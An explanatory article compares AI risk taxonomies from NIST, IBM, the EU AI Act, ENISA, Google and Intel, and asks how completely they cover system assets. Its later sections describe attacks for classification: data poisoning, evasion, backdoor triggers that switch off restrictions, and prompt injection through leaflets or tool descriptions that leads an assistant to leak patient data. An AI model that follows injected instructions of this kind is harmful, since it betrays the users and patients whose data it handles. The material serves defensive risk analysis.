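# Completeness of AI risk taxonomies and the asset categories they cover

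## What an AI risk taxonomy classifies

An AI risk taxonomy sorts what can go wrong with artificial intelligence, and the sources of those problems, into categories. Companies use taxonomies to decide what to check before a release, regulators use them to decide what a developer must document, and researchers use them to label incident reports. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, describe an MIT collection of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The frameworks do not share a vocabulary, and Previtali and Furtado write in *Naming the unseen* that overlapping terms and inconsistent categories make the risks hard to compare.

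Many taxonomies have two main headings, one for the data a model learns from and one for the model itself. Whether two headings are enough depends on what else a working AI system contains and on what the taxonomy is for.

### The parts of a working system

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers train it by running it over a large body of examples, the training data, and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. The weights then contain what the model has learned, so a thief who copies them has most of what the developer paid for. The model and its training data are also not fully separate. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, warns that a trained model encodes information about its training data,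 and that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the model.

Inference means running a trained model on a new input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer. It normally does not change the model's weights.

Most products include much more than the model. With retrieval, software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the input, so the model can answer from a price list or leaflet that was not in its training data. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, as well as producing text. The model only writes a request for the action, and ordinary software carries it out using whatever passwords and permissions the operator has given it. The weights, the document store, the tools, the login the tools use, and any safeguards that monitor these parts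 are all system components.

### From an actor to a harm

Suppose a dental practice runs an assistant that answers patients' questions from a folder of leaflets. The practice dismisses a receptionist but forgets to cancel their password. The receptionist logs in from home and changes the dose on the painkiller leaflet. The assistant retrieves the leaflet and tells a patient the wrong dose, and the patient falls ill.

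The leaflet is an asset, something that needs protection because it is of value to a person or organisation. The tampering is a threat, an event or action that could damage an asset. The receptionist is the threat actor, meaning the person, group or other agent whose actions carry out a threat. The live password is a vulnerability, a weakness in a component or process through which a threat can cause damage. The illness is the harm that someone suffers as a result.

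An asset can be damaged without being destroyed. *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), a draft of the new overview of security management from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines information security as preserving three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that unauthorised people do not get the information, integrity means that it is accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised people can use it when they need it. The dental leaflet was still in its folder, where anyone on the staff could open it, but the loss of integrity alone was enough to damage it.

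Someone who has to file this incident can start from any link in the chain.

| Link | In the dental practice | A category that would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | The dismissed receptionist | Insiders and former staff |
| Vulnerability | The password nobody cancelled | Weak access control |
| Threat | The change to the dose | Tampering with stored documents |
| Asset | The leaflet | Information the system retrieves |
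| Harm | The patient's illness | Physical injury |

All five filings are correct, and published schemes differ in the same way. ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019), a risk-assessment guide from the French cybersecurity agency, sorts attackers by profile, including an "avenger" whose example is a dismissed employee. MIT's collection sorts its risks twice, once by cause and once by the area in which the harm falls. ETSI's threat tree would put the altered leaflet under information corruption, a kind of manipulation. But the receptionist also posed as a current member of staff, and the tree has a separate branch for masquerade. ETSI acknowledges that an attacker may have to masquerade as an authorised user before corrupting any data, and that a simple tree does not easily express attacks with several steps.

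The choice of link affects what the practice notices. Using a taxonomy of harms, it would write down "a patient could get wrong advice" but overlook the password. A taxonomy of vulnerabilities would include the password, but the practice might not see how serious the consequences could be. Because two taxonomies can both cover an incident without sharing a single category, comparing their lengths is nearly meaningless.

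Even without the receptionist, the patient could fall ill if a colleague uploaded last year's leaflet by mistake or a software update scrambled the decimal points. For this reason risk managers also use a wider term, risk source, for anything that can give rise to harm, alone or in combination, whether or not anyone intends it. ISO/IEC 27005, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), which gives guidance on managing security risks, divides risk sources into human, environmental and technical ones, and its human sources include unintentional ones. Threat actors are only one part of the human group. The standard also defines a vulnerability as a weakness of an asset or of a control, which is a measure that maintains or modifies risk. A safeguard can therefore be the weak point, as the password check was at the dental practice.

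A long chain of events can lead to harm without an attacker. Golpayegani and colleagues model a real case, Uber's Real Time ID check, which used facial recognition to confirm that the person driving was the registered driver. After two failures in a row, drivers lost their contract and, with it, their driver and vehicle licences. Reports of wrongful failures came especially from drivers who belonged to ethnic minorities or vulnerable groups. An analyst could classify this case under a flaw in the model or under the rule that two failures end a contract. That rule is a decision about how to use the model, and it would do damage with any system that makes mistakes.

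The Uber case also raises the question of whose harm counts. ISO/IEC define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the objectives of the organisation doing the assessment. A list based only on the company's objectives could include a driver's lost income only as a legal cost. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and focuses on people's health, safety and fundamental rights. To address this mismatch, Golpayegani and colleagues split the last link in two. A consequence is the direct outcome that affects objectives, and an impact is what that outcome then does to individuals, groups, society or the environment.

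### Primary and supporting assets

"Anything of value" is a very broad definition. SecAware's *What are "information assets"?* (2022), a blog post on the security standards, objects that the definition includes paperclips, and says that experts on the responsible committee argued for years over what an information asset is.

ISO/IEC 27002 (ISO/IEC, 2022), the catalogue of security controls that accompanies 27005, divides assets into primary assets, which are information and business processes or activities, and the supporting assets they rely on. Supporting assets include hardware, software, networks, personnel, sites and the organisation's structure. For the dental practice, giving correct advice and the content of the leaflets are primary assets, while the server, the login system, the staff and the building are supporting assets.

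The French method uses the division to connect feared events with the actions that could cause them. Analysts begin by listing the "business assets" (the primary ones, in ISO/IEC's terms), the supporting assets under each, and the events they most fear. They then pair likely attackers with likely aims, trace the routes an attacker might take, including routes through suppliers and partners, and break each route down into elementary actions. In ANSSI's diagram of the method, the feared event always concerns a business asset, while the elementary actions all fall on supporting assets. An attacker cannot attack "correct advice" directly, but has to go through a supporting asset such as a password, a server or a person. ANSSI therefore lists some supporting assets that few people would connect with computing, including printed documents, spoken exchanges, air conditioning and the power supply.

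This way of working conforms to the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27005, according to a later guide by ANSSI (2024). That edition, the fourth, is still current, and a status table from the Japanese body JIPDEC (2025) shows no revision under way. It introduced a distinction between two ways of finding risks. An asset-based search starts from an organisation's assets and looks for what could damage each one. An event-based search starts from what could happen and works back towards causes. The asset-based search can only be as good as its list of assets, which is why a taxonomy's headings matter so much.

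In this scheme, an AI model can be a primary or a supporting asset, depending on the organisation. For a developer that sells access to a model, the weights are valuable information and so a primary asset. The dental practice rents its model, which is one of many supporting assets, along with the leaflet folder and the login system. The practice may hold no training data. "Data and models" therefore covers the most valuable assets of an organisation like the developer, but only a fairly small part of what could fail in one like the practice.

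### Taxonomies, inventories, registers and bills of materials

A taxonomy contains categories but no facts about anyone in particular. The relation "is a" links the categories. In ETSI's example, a forgery is a manipulation, and a manipulation is a threat.

An inventory lists the assets, risk sources and risks of one system or organisation. The dental practice's inventory would have a line for the leaflet folder and one for each login. ISO/IEC 27002 recommends an inventory of information and associated assets, with an owner for each, but according to IsecT's *Information asset checklist* (2022), the standard gives only a few examples of what to include. Someone starting an inventory needs prompts, which a taxonomy's categories can supply.

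A risk register is a narrower, working document that tracks the risks an organisation has already identified, usually with an estimate of likelihood and severity, a planned response and a risk owner. ISO/IEC defines the risk owner as whoever has the accountability and authority to manage the risk. A typical entry is "Former staff could alter leaflets; practice manager to cancel passwords on the last working day". A bill of materials records the components of a system and their origins, such as which version of which model the practice rents and from whom, but not what might go wrong.

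The four documents draw on one another, so a gap in the taxonomy tends to spread to the rest. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of techniques from aviation, finance and other industries, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommend taxonomies partly because other techniques use them. Checklists depend on taxonomies, and diagrams that trace a risk back to its causes can too. Koessler and Schuett warn that an analyst who misses an important category in one of these diagrams also misses the causes that belong in it.

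Koessler and Schuett describe how an organisation builds a taxonomy. It collects the risks it already knows about, arranges them in some useful way, and thinks up the missing items. They reproduce a grid by Google DeepMind researchers that sets three technical sources of misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) against two paths to catastrophe. Published scenarios filled four of the six cells, and the two empty ones show where to look next. But a grid exposes only the gaps between its own rows and columns, so a missing column leaves no empty cell to reveal it.

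### What "complete" can mean

Taxonomy makers typically want their categories to be mutually exclusive, so that no risk fits two categories, and collectively exhaustive, so that every relevant risk fits one. Koessler and Schuett think this is rarely possible in practice. They advise companies to keep at least two complementary schemes for catastrophic risks and to review all their schemes regularly, for example every three or six months. Golpayegani and colleagues built a vocabulary with 402 classes, 44 of them risk sources, but say that building an exhaustive and commonly agreed taxonomy was not practical for them. Formal definitions also allow for unknowns. ISO/IEC note that the risk remaining after treatment can include unidentified risk, and ETSI's mathematical sketch of an ontology (a taxonomy enriched with other kinds of relation) includes an error term for unknown concepts.

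A taxonomy is complete when every relevant risk source within its declared scope has a category that would lead a user to record it. Absolute completeness is a poor standard because nobody can check a list against everything that might go wrong.

The final condition, about leading a user to record the source, is the hardest to meet. A list can have a place for every source but be too general to prompt users to record many of them. Adding the heading "other" makes any list exhaustive. ISO/IEC's division into human, environmental and technical sources is also nearly exhaustive, and it is sound as a definition. Yet a dental practice that worked through those three categories would probably not record "passwords of people who have left", whereas the heading "access rights of former staff" would prompt it to do so.

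Measured against a stated scope, any given risk source is in one of three states:

- **Covered.** The taxonomy has a category that would lead a user to record it.
- **Excluded by declaration.** The makers of the taxonomy state that they leave it out.
- **Omitted in silence.** It has no category, and no statement accounts for its absence.

Golpayegani and colleagues state that they cover only AI systems and leave out general-purpose AI models, because the AI Act has a different risk-management process for those. The introduction to ANSSI's table of attacker profiles likewise limits it to intentional risk origins, so a user who is worried about accidents knows to look elsewhere. If the dental practice had relied on a list called "AI risks" that covered only attacks on training data and models, it would have had no such warning. The old password would have been missing from the list, and the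 practice could easily have taken its absence as a sign that it was safe.

Declaring an exclusion does not make it wise. A developer could declare the most dangerous part of a system out of scope, and the user would gain only the chance to object. Some disclaimers also fall short of a declaration. ANSSI label their table of supporting assets an "incomplete list", which is honest but does not identify what is missing. Deciding whether a taxonomy covers an item also takes judgement. One analyst might say that a heading such as "insecure infrastructure" covers the receptionist's password, while another might object that no dentist would think of it there. Anyone who wants to quantify coverage therefore has to set a rule for such cases beforehand.

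## Taxonomies organised around data and models

A data-and-model taxonomy groups risks mainly into attacks on, or failures of, data and models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a detailed one for people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. IBM has built a broader catalogue for companies around the same two assets. European Union legislators also used data and models as examples of assets in the AI Act.

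### How an author arrives at an entry

Taxonomies organised around data and models define each risk by an asset, a stage in that asset's life, and a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, a spam filter's training data are emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. If an attacker adds misleading emails to the collection before training, its integrity fails. This is called data poisoning. Once the filter is running, an outsider might work out from its answers that a particular person's emails were in the collection. This failure of confidentiality is called membership inference.

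Classifying an attack by the harm it does takes care, because damage to one asset passes to another. Poisoning always harms the integrity of the data, but it may also make the filter trained on that data unusable, which is a loss of availability. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by their effect on the whole system, so it puts that case under availability.

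*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel (2025), lists assets separately and records what power an attacker gains over each. Under its scheme, an attacker who can change a training dataset at will can only "influence" the resulting model, which is a weaker power. It also divides confidentiality into four degrees: an attacker may read all of an asset, read part of it, infer its properties from its behaviour, or observe only whether and how often a system uses it.

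### What can go wrong with data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples to make the trained model worse. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters that used spam containing long runs of words from legitimate emails. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked more legitimate mail. If the developer collects examples from the public, an attacker can poison the data without breaking into any system. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was learning from its conversations, in less than 24 hours.

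Developers of large language models face this problem at the scale of the web. A dataset's publisher may distribute web addresses instead of the content, so an attacker can buy some of the domains and put new material there. The publisher can defend against this by issuing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that stop matching when the content changes.

A poisoning attack that ruins a whole filter will show up in ordinary accuracy tests, but a targeted attack changes the answers to only a few chosen inputs, so overall accuracy hardly moves. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks notoriously hard to defend against.

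Training data can also leak. In the simplest case, a thief copies the records from wherever the developer keeps them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, warns that organisations often store sensitive training data in a single location for efficient retrieval during training. *AI Risk Atlas*, IBM's catalogue (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), also includes leaks that start with a user putting personal information into a prompt. The operator may store the prompt and reuse it for retraining, and the information can then appear in an answer to someone else.

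Data can be of poor quality or biased without any attacker being involved. If a hospital's records mostly concern older men, a model trained on them will probably make worse predictions for young women. IBM's catalogue has an entry for this, "unrepresentative data", and another for historical and social bias in the data. A third, "data contamination", includes training by mistake on examples set aside for testing, which can make the model look better in tests than it is in use. A fourth covers retraining a model on its own unchecked output, which can make each version worse than the last.

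Poisoned data and poor-quality data can have the same effect. If loan examples are mislabelled, a model can learn to reject good applicants from one postcode, whether the mislabelling was sabotage or a clerk's mistake. But a list of attacks covers only the sabotage. The Australian Cyber Security Centre matches the risks in its guidance to NIST's numbered attacks. It lists five attack numbers for data poisoning, but for low-quality or biased data it lists "None (not an intentional attack)".

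### What can go wrong with a model

Evasion leaves the model alone and changes the input. Suppose a classifier *f* correctly labels an image *x* as a stop sign. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ that produces a different label *t*, such as "speed limit":

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which way to change each pixel. An attacker without them can query the model repeatedly, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also compute the change on a substitute model and try it on the real one, which often works because different models tend to make similar mistakes.

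Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers and a face-recognition system with printed spectacle frames. Criminals seem to use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, fake websites that trick people into giving up passwords. Among 4,600 samples the detector marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 evasion attempts, which used tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, rates evasion as highly relevant to autonomous vehicles and less so to ordinary business analytics.

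In model extraction, an attacker submits many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct the model or some of its properties. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have shown that attackers cannot extract an exact copy, so the realistic goal is a different model that performs about as well. Attackers can still recover parts of a model exactly, or nearly so. One team recovered an entire layer of some commercial language models, up to a mathematical symmetry, through the ordinary query interface. Other researchers have used a computer's electromagnetic emissions to recover simple neural networks. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, since an attacker who knows the weights can calculate much better evasion attacks.

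An attacker can also query a model to learn about its training data. Models usually make smaller errors on their training examples than on new ones, so a simple membership inference attack measures the model's error on a record and guesses that the record was in the training set if the error is below a threshold, such as the average training error. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, correctly guessing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Language models can also leak passages of their training text. Researchers recovered further fragments of a *New York Times* article by giving a model one sentence of it and having the model continue from its own output.

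In membership inference, the attacker queries the model, but the damage is to the data, so a taxonomy could reasonably put the entry under either heading. It needs to be separate from model extraction because the defences differ. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the result, protects against membership inference but offers no guarantee against copying the model.

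A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger. In the first published attack, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class, but still classified other images normally. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase that switches off the model's restrictions.

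An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the data, altering the weights directly or tampering with the training code. Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors that persisted after users fine-tuned the model, and others that persisted through additional safety training. A developer who starts from someone else's model may therefore inherit a backdoor without handling poisoned data.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents together, with no separate channel for commands. A sentence in a document can therefore act as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the user types the unwanted instruction. Direct injection that aims to get round the model's restrictions is called jailbreaking. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the instruction in something the system will read.

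The dismissed receptionist from the dental practice could have done this instead of changing the dose, by adding a line to the leaflet that told the assistant to recommend a friend's clinic. The model might have complied. Such attacks leave the weights and training data unchanged, and the consequences can be more serious when the system has tools. An assistant with access to email might forward private messages to the attacker, or send a copy of the malicious email to everyone in the user's address book.

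### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, which assigns labels or estimates numbers, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They then classify each attack by the stage of learning at which it happens and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The attack on the spam filter, for example, happened during training, and the attacker aimed to destroy availability, needed control of some training data, and had full knowledge of the system, which makes it a "white-box" attack. A "black-box" attacker has little or no such knowledge, and "gray-box" attackers are in between.

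For predictive AI, the taxonomy lists the familiar attacker goals of compromising confidentiality, integrity and availability, although it calls confidentiality "privacy" and uses the word for a model's secrets as well as a person's. For generative AI it adds misuse, which means getting round restrictions that the system's owner has imposed. It also distinguishes attackers by their capabilities. Someone who can only send queries is limited to attacks such as extraction and evasion, while someone who controls web pages that the system will read can carry out indirect prompt injection. This makes the taxonomy useful to a defender who knows roughly what an outsider can reach.

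Because the index sorts attacks by goal, many appear more than once. Prompt injection, for example, is listed under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. The categories therefore overlap, but the repetition helps readers worried only about leaks find prompt injection under privacy.

Vassilev and colleagues state most of the taxonomy's limits themselves. They acknowledge that AI systems are also exposed to attacks that resemble traditional cyberattacks, including attacks on the platforms they run on, but leave those to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. They also exclude design flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, and do not claim that the list is exhaustive. The taxonomy still covers some infrastructure when it gives an attacker a route to the model, as with the electromagnetic emissions.

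This list would only partly help the dental practice. The altered leaflet fairly closely matches "knowledge base poisoning", which means planting false material in the documents a system retrieves. The password that nobody cancelled is outside the list's scope, and a reader of the introduction would know to look for it elsewhere.

The taxonomy only partly covers suppliers. Its index has a heading for supply chain attacks, but the only entry under it is model poisoning, which means tampering with the model itself. The text also discusses poisoned data from outside sources and mentions that AI inherits the usual problems of third-party software, but its scope is limited to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore had no exact match for malicious code hidden in a saved model file, and records it as "part of" the general supply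 chain heading.

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, also rate NIST's supply chain coverage as "Partial". They work for Cisco, and their table gives Cisco's own framework a "Yes" on all seven dimensions, so the comparison is hardly neutral. However, NIST's text supports their supply chain rating.

### IBM's AI Risk Atlas

Bagehorn and colleagues sort risks by where they originate. Three of their headings follow information through a model: training data, inference and output. A fourth, "non-technical", covers legal, governance and social risks. The March 2025 edition had only these four. By July there was a fifth, "agentic", for risks from agents, and it was already the largest.

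| Heading, July 2025 | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 16 | Data bias, uncertain data provenance |
| Inference | 18 | Evasion attack, prompt leaking |
| Output | 21 | Hallucination, over- or under-reliance |
| Non-technical | 18 | Legal accountability, impact on the environment |
| Agentic | 22 | Function calling hallucination, discriminatory actions |

The 95 entries in IBM's Atlas cover much that NIST leaves out. Most of those under training data concern law, privacy, ownership, accuracy or documentation, and only data poisoning is named after an attack. "Over- or under-reliance" covers people trusting a model too much or too little, and another entry covers choosing the wrong measure when testing for a risk. The Atlas gives less detail about how attacks work, because IBM designed it for companies that want to know which risks apply to a planned use. It grew out of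 white papers by IBM's AI Ethics Board and was also intended as a single source of information on known AI risks.

IBM's *AI risk atlas* also labels each entry by its relation to generative AI. In the online version from February 2025, data poisoning is "traditional", evasion is "amplified" by generative AI, and prompt injection is "specific" to it. A company that already has a risk list for older models can use the labels to find what it needs to add.

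None of the five headings is for infrastructure or suppliers, though some entries touch on both. "Uncertain data provenance" covers the risk that outside data may be falsified or manipulated. "Mitigation and maintenance" includes the difficulty of keeping an agent's many components and dependencies up to date. This coverage is scattered, and a dental practice working through the headings would find little to remind it of a former receptionist's password. Unlike NIST, Bagehorn and colleagues do not say that they have left ordinary infrastructure to other lists, so much of this gap counts as a silent omission.

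The Atlas also gives a reason to read definitions before counting matches between lists. In the March 2025 text, Bagehorn and colleagues define "extraction attack" as inferring sensitive characteristics of the people in the training data, which is the definition of attribute inference. The online version lists the two attacks separately, so the March definition is probably a copying error. Anyone who compared only the names would wrongly conclude that the March text covers model theft.

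### The EU AI Act

The AI Act gives a short list of attacks rather than a full taxonomy, but providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or education, have to address it. Recital 76, part of the explanatory text before the articles, gives training datasets and trained models as examples of "AI specific assets". It pairs the datasets with data poisoning, and the models with adversarial attacks and membership inference.

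Article 15(5) contains the duty itself. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks:

- manipulation of the training dataset (data poisoning)
- manipulation of pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)
- inputs designed to make the model fail (adversarial examples, or model evasion)
- confidentiality attacks
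- model flaws

The last item is not really an attack, and the Act does not explain it further. It could cover almost anything wrong with a model, so the list is broad but not very helpful for identifying specific risks.

The Act protects more than the two assets covered by these items. The same paragraph begins with a general duty to make systems resilient against attempts by unauthorised people to exploit their vulnerabilities, whatever the route. Recital 76 also mentions attacks through a system's other digital assets and the underlying computing infrastructure, and says providers should take that infrastructure into account as appropriate. The reference to "pre-trained components" brings in suppliers, since providers often obtain these components from other companies.

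Other provisions of the Act cover faults that involve no attacker. Article 15(4) concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, and Article 10 sets quality standards for training data and requires providers to examine that data for bias. A company that copied only the data-and-model list in Article 15(5) into its risk register would therefore miss much of what the Act requires.

### Why the design became common

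The main reason to organise a taxonomy around data and models is that doing so isolates what is new about machine learning. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues explain that developers write the rules of a conventional program, whereas an AI system's rules come from an analysis of data. An attacker can therefore change what the system does by changing that data, without changing any code. Security teams already had lists that covered stolen passwords and faulty software, but those lists had no obvious place for a spam filter whose code works as intended but which has learned to misclassify email.

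The design also matches how researchers divide their work. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Terms such as "evasion" and "membership inference" come from this literature, so someone who finds one in a taxonomy can look up published attacks, tests and defences. The numbered entries also let other organisations refer to an attack, as the Australian guidance does, without redefining it.

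Such a list shows which attacks are possible but gives little indication of how likely they are, and it can reflect what researchers study more than what tends to happen. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, devote long passages to poisoning, although they say it is difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training.

Another reason to start from assets, according to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, is that assets change more slowly than attacks. An analyst who works from a list of attacks has to review the whole product again whenever a new one appears. If the analyst instead records once what each weakness would let someone do to each asset, new attacks can be checked against that record. The method also helps a company that buys a model it cannot inspect, because the company can write down its assumptions about the model's safety and reason from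 them.

This is a good argument for organising a list around assets, but not for limiting it to two. The Intel paper lists eight types of AI asset: inputs, outputs, details or explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, validation criteria, validation results, and the settings that developers choose for a model and its training. Some of these don't fit easily under "data" or "model". Validation results, for example, show where a model fails, so a stolen test report could help an attacker find its weak points. A developer whose list included only "training data" and "model" might not think to protect that report.

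Even so, the lists overlap substantially. The table shows the entries that most of them share, using each list's own terms where it has them. It includes Huwyler because that scheme is more recent and is meant to cover both attacks and accidental failures.

| Entry | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Bagehorn and colleagues (IBM) | EU AI Act | Huwyler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Targeted data poisoning |
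| Leaked training data | Data extraction | Confidential information in data | Confidentiality attacks | Sensitive data leakage |
| Poor or biased data | Excluded by declaration | Data bias; unrepresentative data | In Article 10, not 15(5) | Data imbalance bias |
| Crafted inputs | Evasion | Evasion attack | Adversarial examples; model evasion | Evasion attacks |
| Copied model | Model extraction | Extraction attack | Confidentiality attacks | Model extraction/theft |
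| Inference about training data | Membership inference | Membership inference attack | Membership inference (recital 76) | Membership inference |
| Backdoor or altered model | Backdoor poisoning; model poisoning | No separate entry | Model poisoning | Model backdooring |
| Instructions hidden in text | Prompt injection | Prompt injection attack | Not named | Prompt injection |

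## System components beyond data and models

Most of the entries shared by lists of data and model assets concern things that an organisation like the dental practice does not own. Several organisations have published wider lists that cover components such as the practice's login system and retrieval software. The lists differ most over ordinary components, such as servers and passwords, that security teams were protecting long before they had AI systems.

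### ENISA's six categories

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published an early, broad list of AI assets in *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020). The agency identified the assets that needed protection at each stage of a machine learning system's life, from the choice of a business goal to maintenance after release, and sorted them into six categories.

| Category | Assets | Examples |
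|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | Raw data, labelled data, test data |
| Model | 11 | Trained models, training algorithms |
| Actors | 8 | Data engineers, cloud providers, end users |
| Processes | 13 | Data labelling, model tuning |
| Environment and tools | 16 | Cloud services, software libraries, processors |
| Artefacts | 14 | Access control lists, test cases, model architecture |

Data and models account for 21 of the 72 assets. The most useful entry for the dental practice is "access control lists", under artefacts. These tables record which users may read or change which files. A practice manager reading that entry would probably think of the dismissed receptionist, but would be much less likely to do so when reading the entries under "data" or "model".

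ENISA also describes how these tables can go wrong. Administrators often give permissions to groups instead of individuals, and one group can join another and inherit its permissions. If a group of sensors with permission to update a dataset joins many other groups, administrators can no longer easily tell what each sensor may do, and an untrusted source may gain permission to change the data.

The report lists 74 threats under eight headings taken from the agency's general work on cybersecurity. The headings include physical attacks, outages, disasters and legal action as well as deliberate abuse. Some threats appear more than once, because the same event can be an accident or sabotage.

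ENISA says that threats to cloud infrastructure, communication networks and sensors "have not been fully explored", and refers readers to its other threat reports. Yet the report's asset table includes both cloud services and communication networks. A company using the table to list its assets would therefore include its cloud service, but find only a brief treatment of that service in the report's list of threats.

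In a footnote, the report also excludes the data sources for AI by treating them as already protected and secure. This is a very large assumption for a system that learns from the public web. It also fits poorly with the threat list, which includes backdoors planted in training data.

ENISA published *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* in 2021 and a framework of good practice in 2023. The framework has three layers: general cybersecurity, measures specific to AI, and measures for particular sectors. ENISA's 2020 asset list remains a good guide to the assets of an organisation that trains its own models. But it predates the current generation of agents and has no entry for the tools a model can call or the notes an agent keeps between tasks.

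### Infrastructure as a heading of its own

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), introduced in 2023, includes a risk map that groups components under data, infrastructure, model and application. Infrastructure covers the code and software frameworks behind a model, the storage for data and models, and the systems that deliver the model to users. Application includes the product people use and any plugins connected to it. One of the map's risks is an "insecure integrated component". In October 2025 Google announced SAIF 2.0, which extended the framework to agents.

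Databricks, which sells a platform for data and AI, takes a similar approach in its AI Security Framework. The second version, from 2025, divides a system into 12 components and lists 62 risks across them. Some components are kinds of data or models, but others are the catalogue that governs access to data, the evaluation of models, and the platform that everything runs on.

Google and Databricks both sell such platforms, which may partly explain why infrastructure is so prominent in their lists. A separate heading has a practical advantage over IBM's scattered entries because anyone who works through either framework has to consider the platform, even if the list omits the particular weakness they face.

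### Intel's rule about parts and wholes

The eight asset types that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose cover more than the data and models that most of their names suggest. "Inputs" include the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved passages, descriptions of the available tools and the results they return. "Outputs" include error messages, which may leak information, and requests for a tool to act. Confidence scores belong to a separate type, "output details or explanations", because some attacks require them.

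Validation criteria are the rules and thresholds used to decide whether a dataset or model is good enough. An attacker who changes them can get a bad model approved without altering the model itself. Hyperparameters, the settings for a model and its training, are also separate from the weights. Manipulated test results can lead developers to choose bad settings.

The analyst then records what an attacker could do to each asset. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues define nine such capabilities: four degrees of read access, four degrees of write access, and one for availability. The table applies them to the dental practice's leaflet folder.

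| Property | Capability | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Inspect | Read every leaflet |
| Confidentiality | Partially inspect | Read some of the leaflets |
| Confidentiality | Indirectly inspect | Work out what the leaflets say from the assistant's answers |
| Confidentiality | Monitor | See whether and how often the assistant uses the folder |
| Integrity | Make arbitrary changes | Rewrite any leaflet at will |
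| Integrity | Make limited changes | Alter one leaflet, or alter several so slightly that staff do not notice |
| Integrity | Influence | Mislead the person who writes the leaflets |
| Integrity | Contribute | Add a leaflet without being able to read the others |
| Availability | Withhold | Stop the assistant from reaching the folder |

A strong capability usually includes weaker ones. Someone who can rewrite every leaflet can also read them, and can withhold them by deleting the folder. "Contribute" includes very little else, since the attacker can see and affect only their own additions. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this capability "uniquely prevalent, and devastating" for AI, although permission to add a file without reading any others sounds fairly harmless in ordinary computing. Their reason follows from their main rule.

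The rule is that control over a part typically gives weaker control over the whole. One example is a tool description, a short text that tells the model what a tool does and how to request it. Suppose a dental practice connects its AI assistant to an outside company's booking tool. Each time a patient asks a question, software combines the practice's instructions, the patient's question and the booking tool's description into one input.

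An attacker who has broken into the booking company can change the description arbitrarily but cannot see the patient's question, so they can only contribute to the complete input. As with any prompt injection, though, one added sentence may be enough to make the assistant include a patient's medical details in every booking request. The attacker has even less control over the output, because changing the input can influence the output but cannot dictate it.

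The same reasoning applies to training data. Suppose a dataset *D* combines *D*₁, which the attacker supplies, with *D*₂, which comes from a trusted source. The attacker may be able to make only limited changes to *D*₁, because staff inspect it during labelling. But the attacker can still contribute to *D* as a whole, which is enough for some backdoor attacks.

Once an analyst has recorded all the capabilities available in a product, checking a new attack is mechanical. Let *F* be the set of recorded capabilities and *R*(*t*) the set of capabilities that attack *t* requires. The attack is possible when

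for every *r* in *R*(*t*), there is some *c* in *F* that satisfies *r*

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate this with a filter that blocks offensive advertisements. To get past it with a backdoor, an attacker must both contribute to the training data and make limited changes to an advertisement to add the trigger. An attacker who has poisoned the data but cannot afford the advertising space fails. The test could exaggerate the danger if it combined one attacker's access to the data with another's advertising budget, so under the paper's method, analysts also distinguish between attackers with different access.

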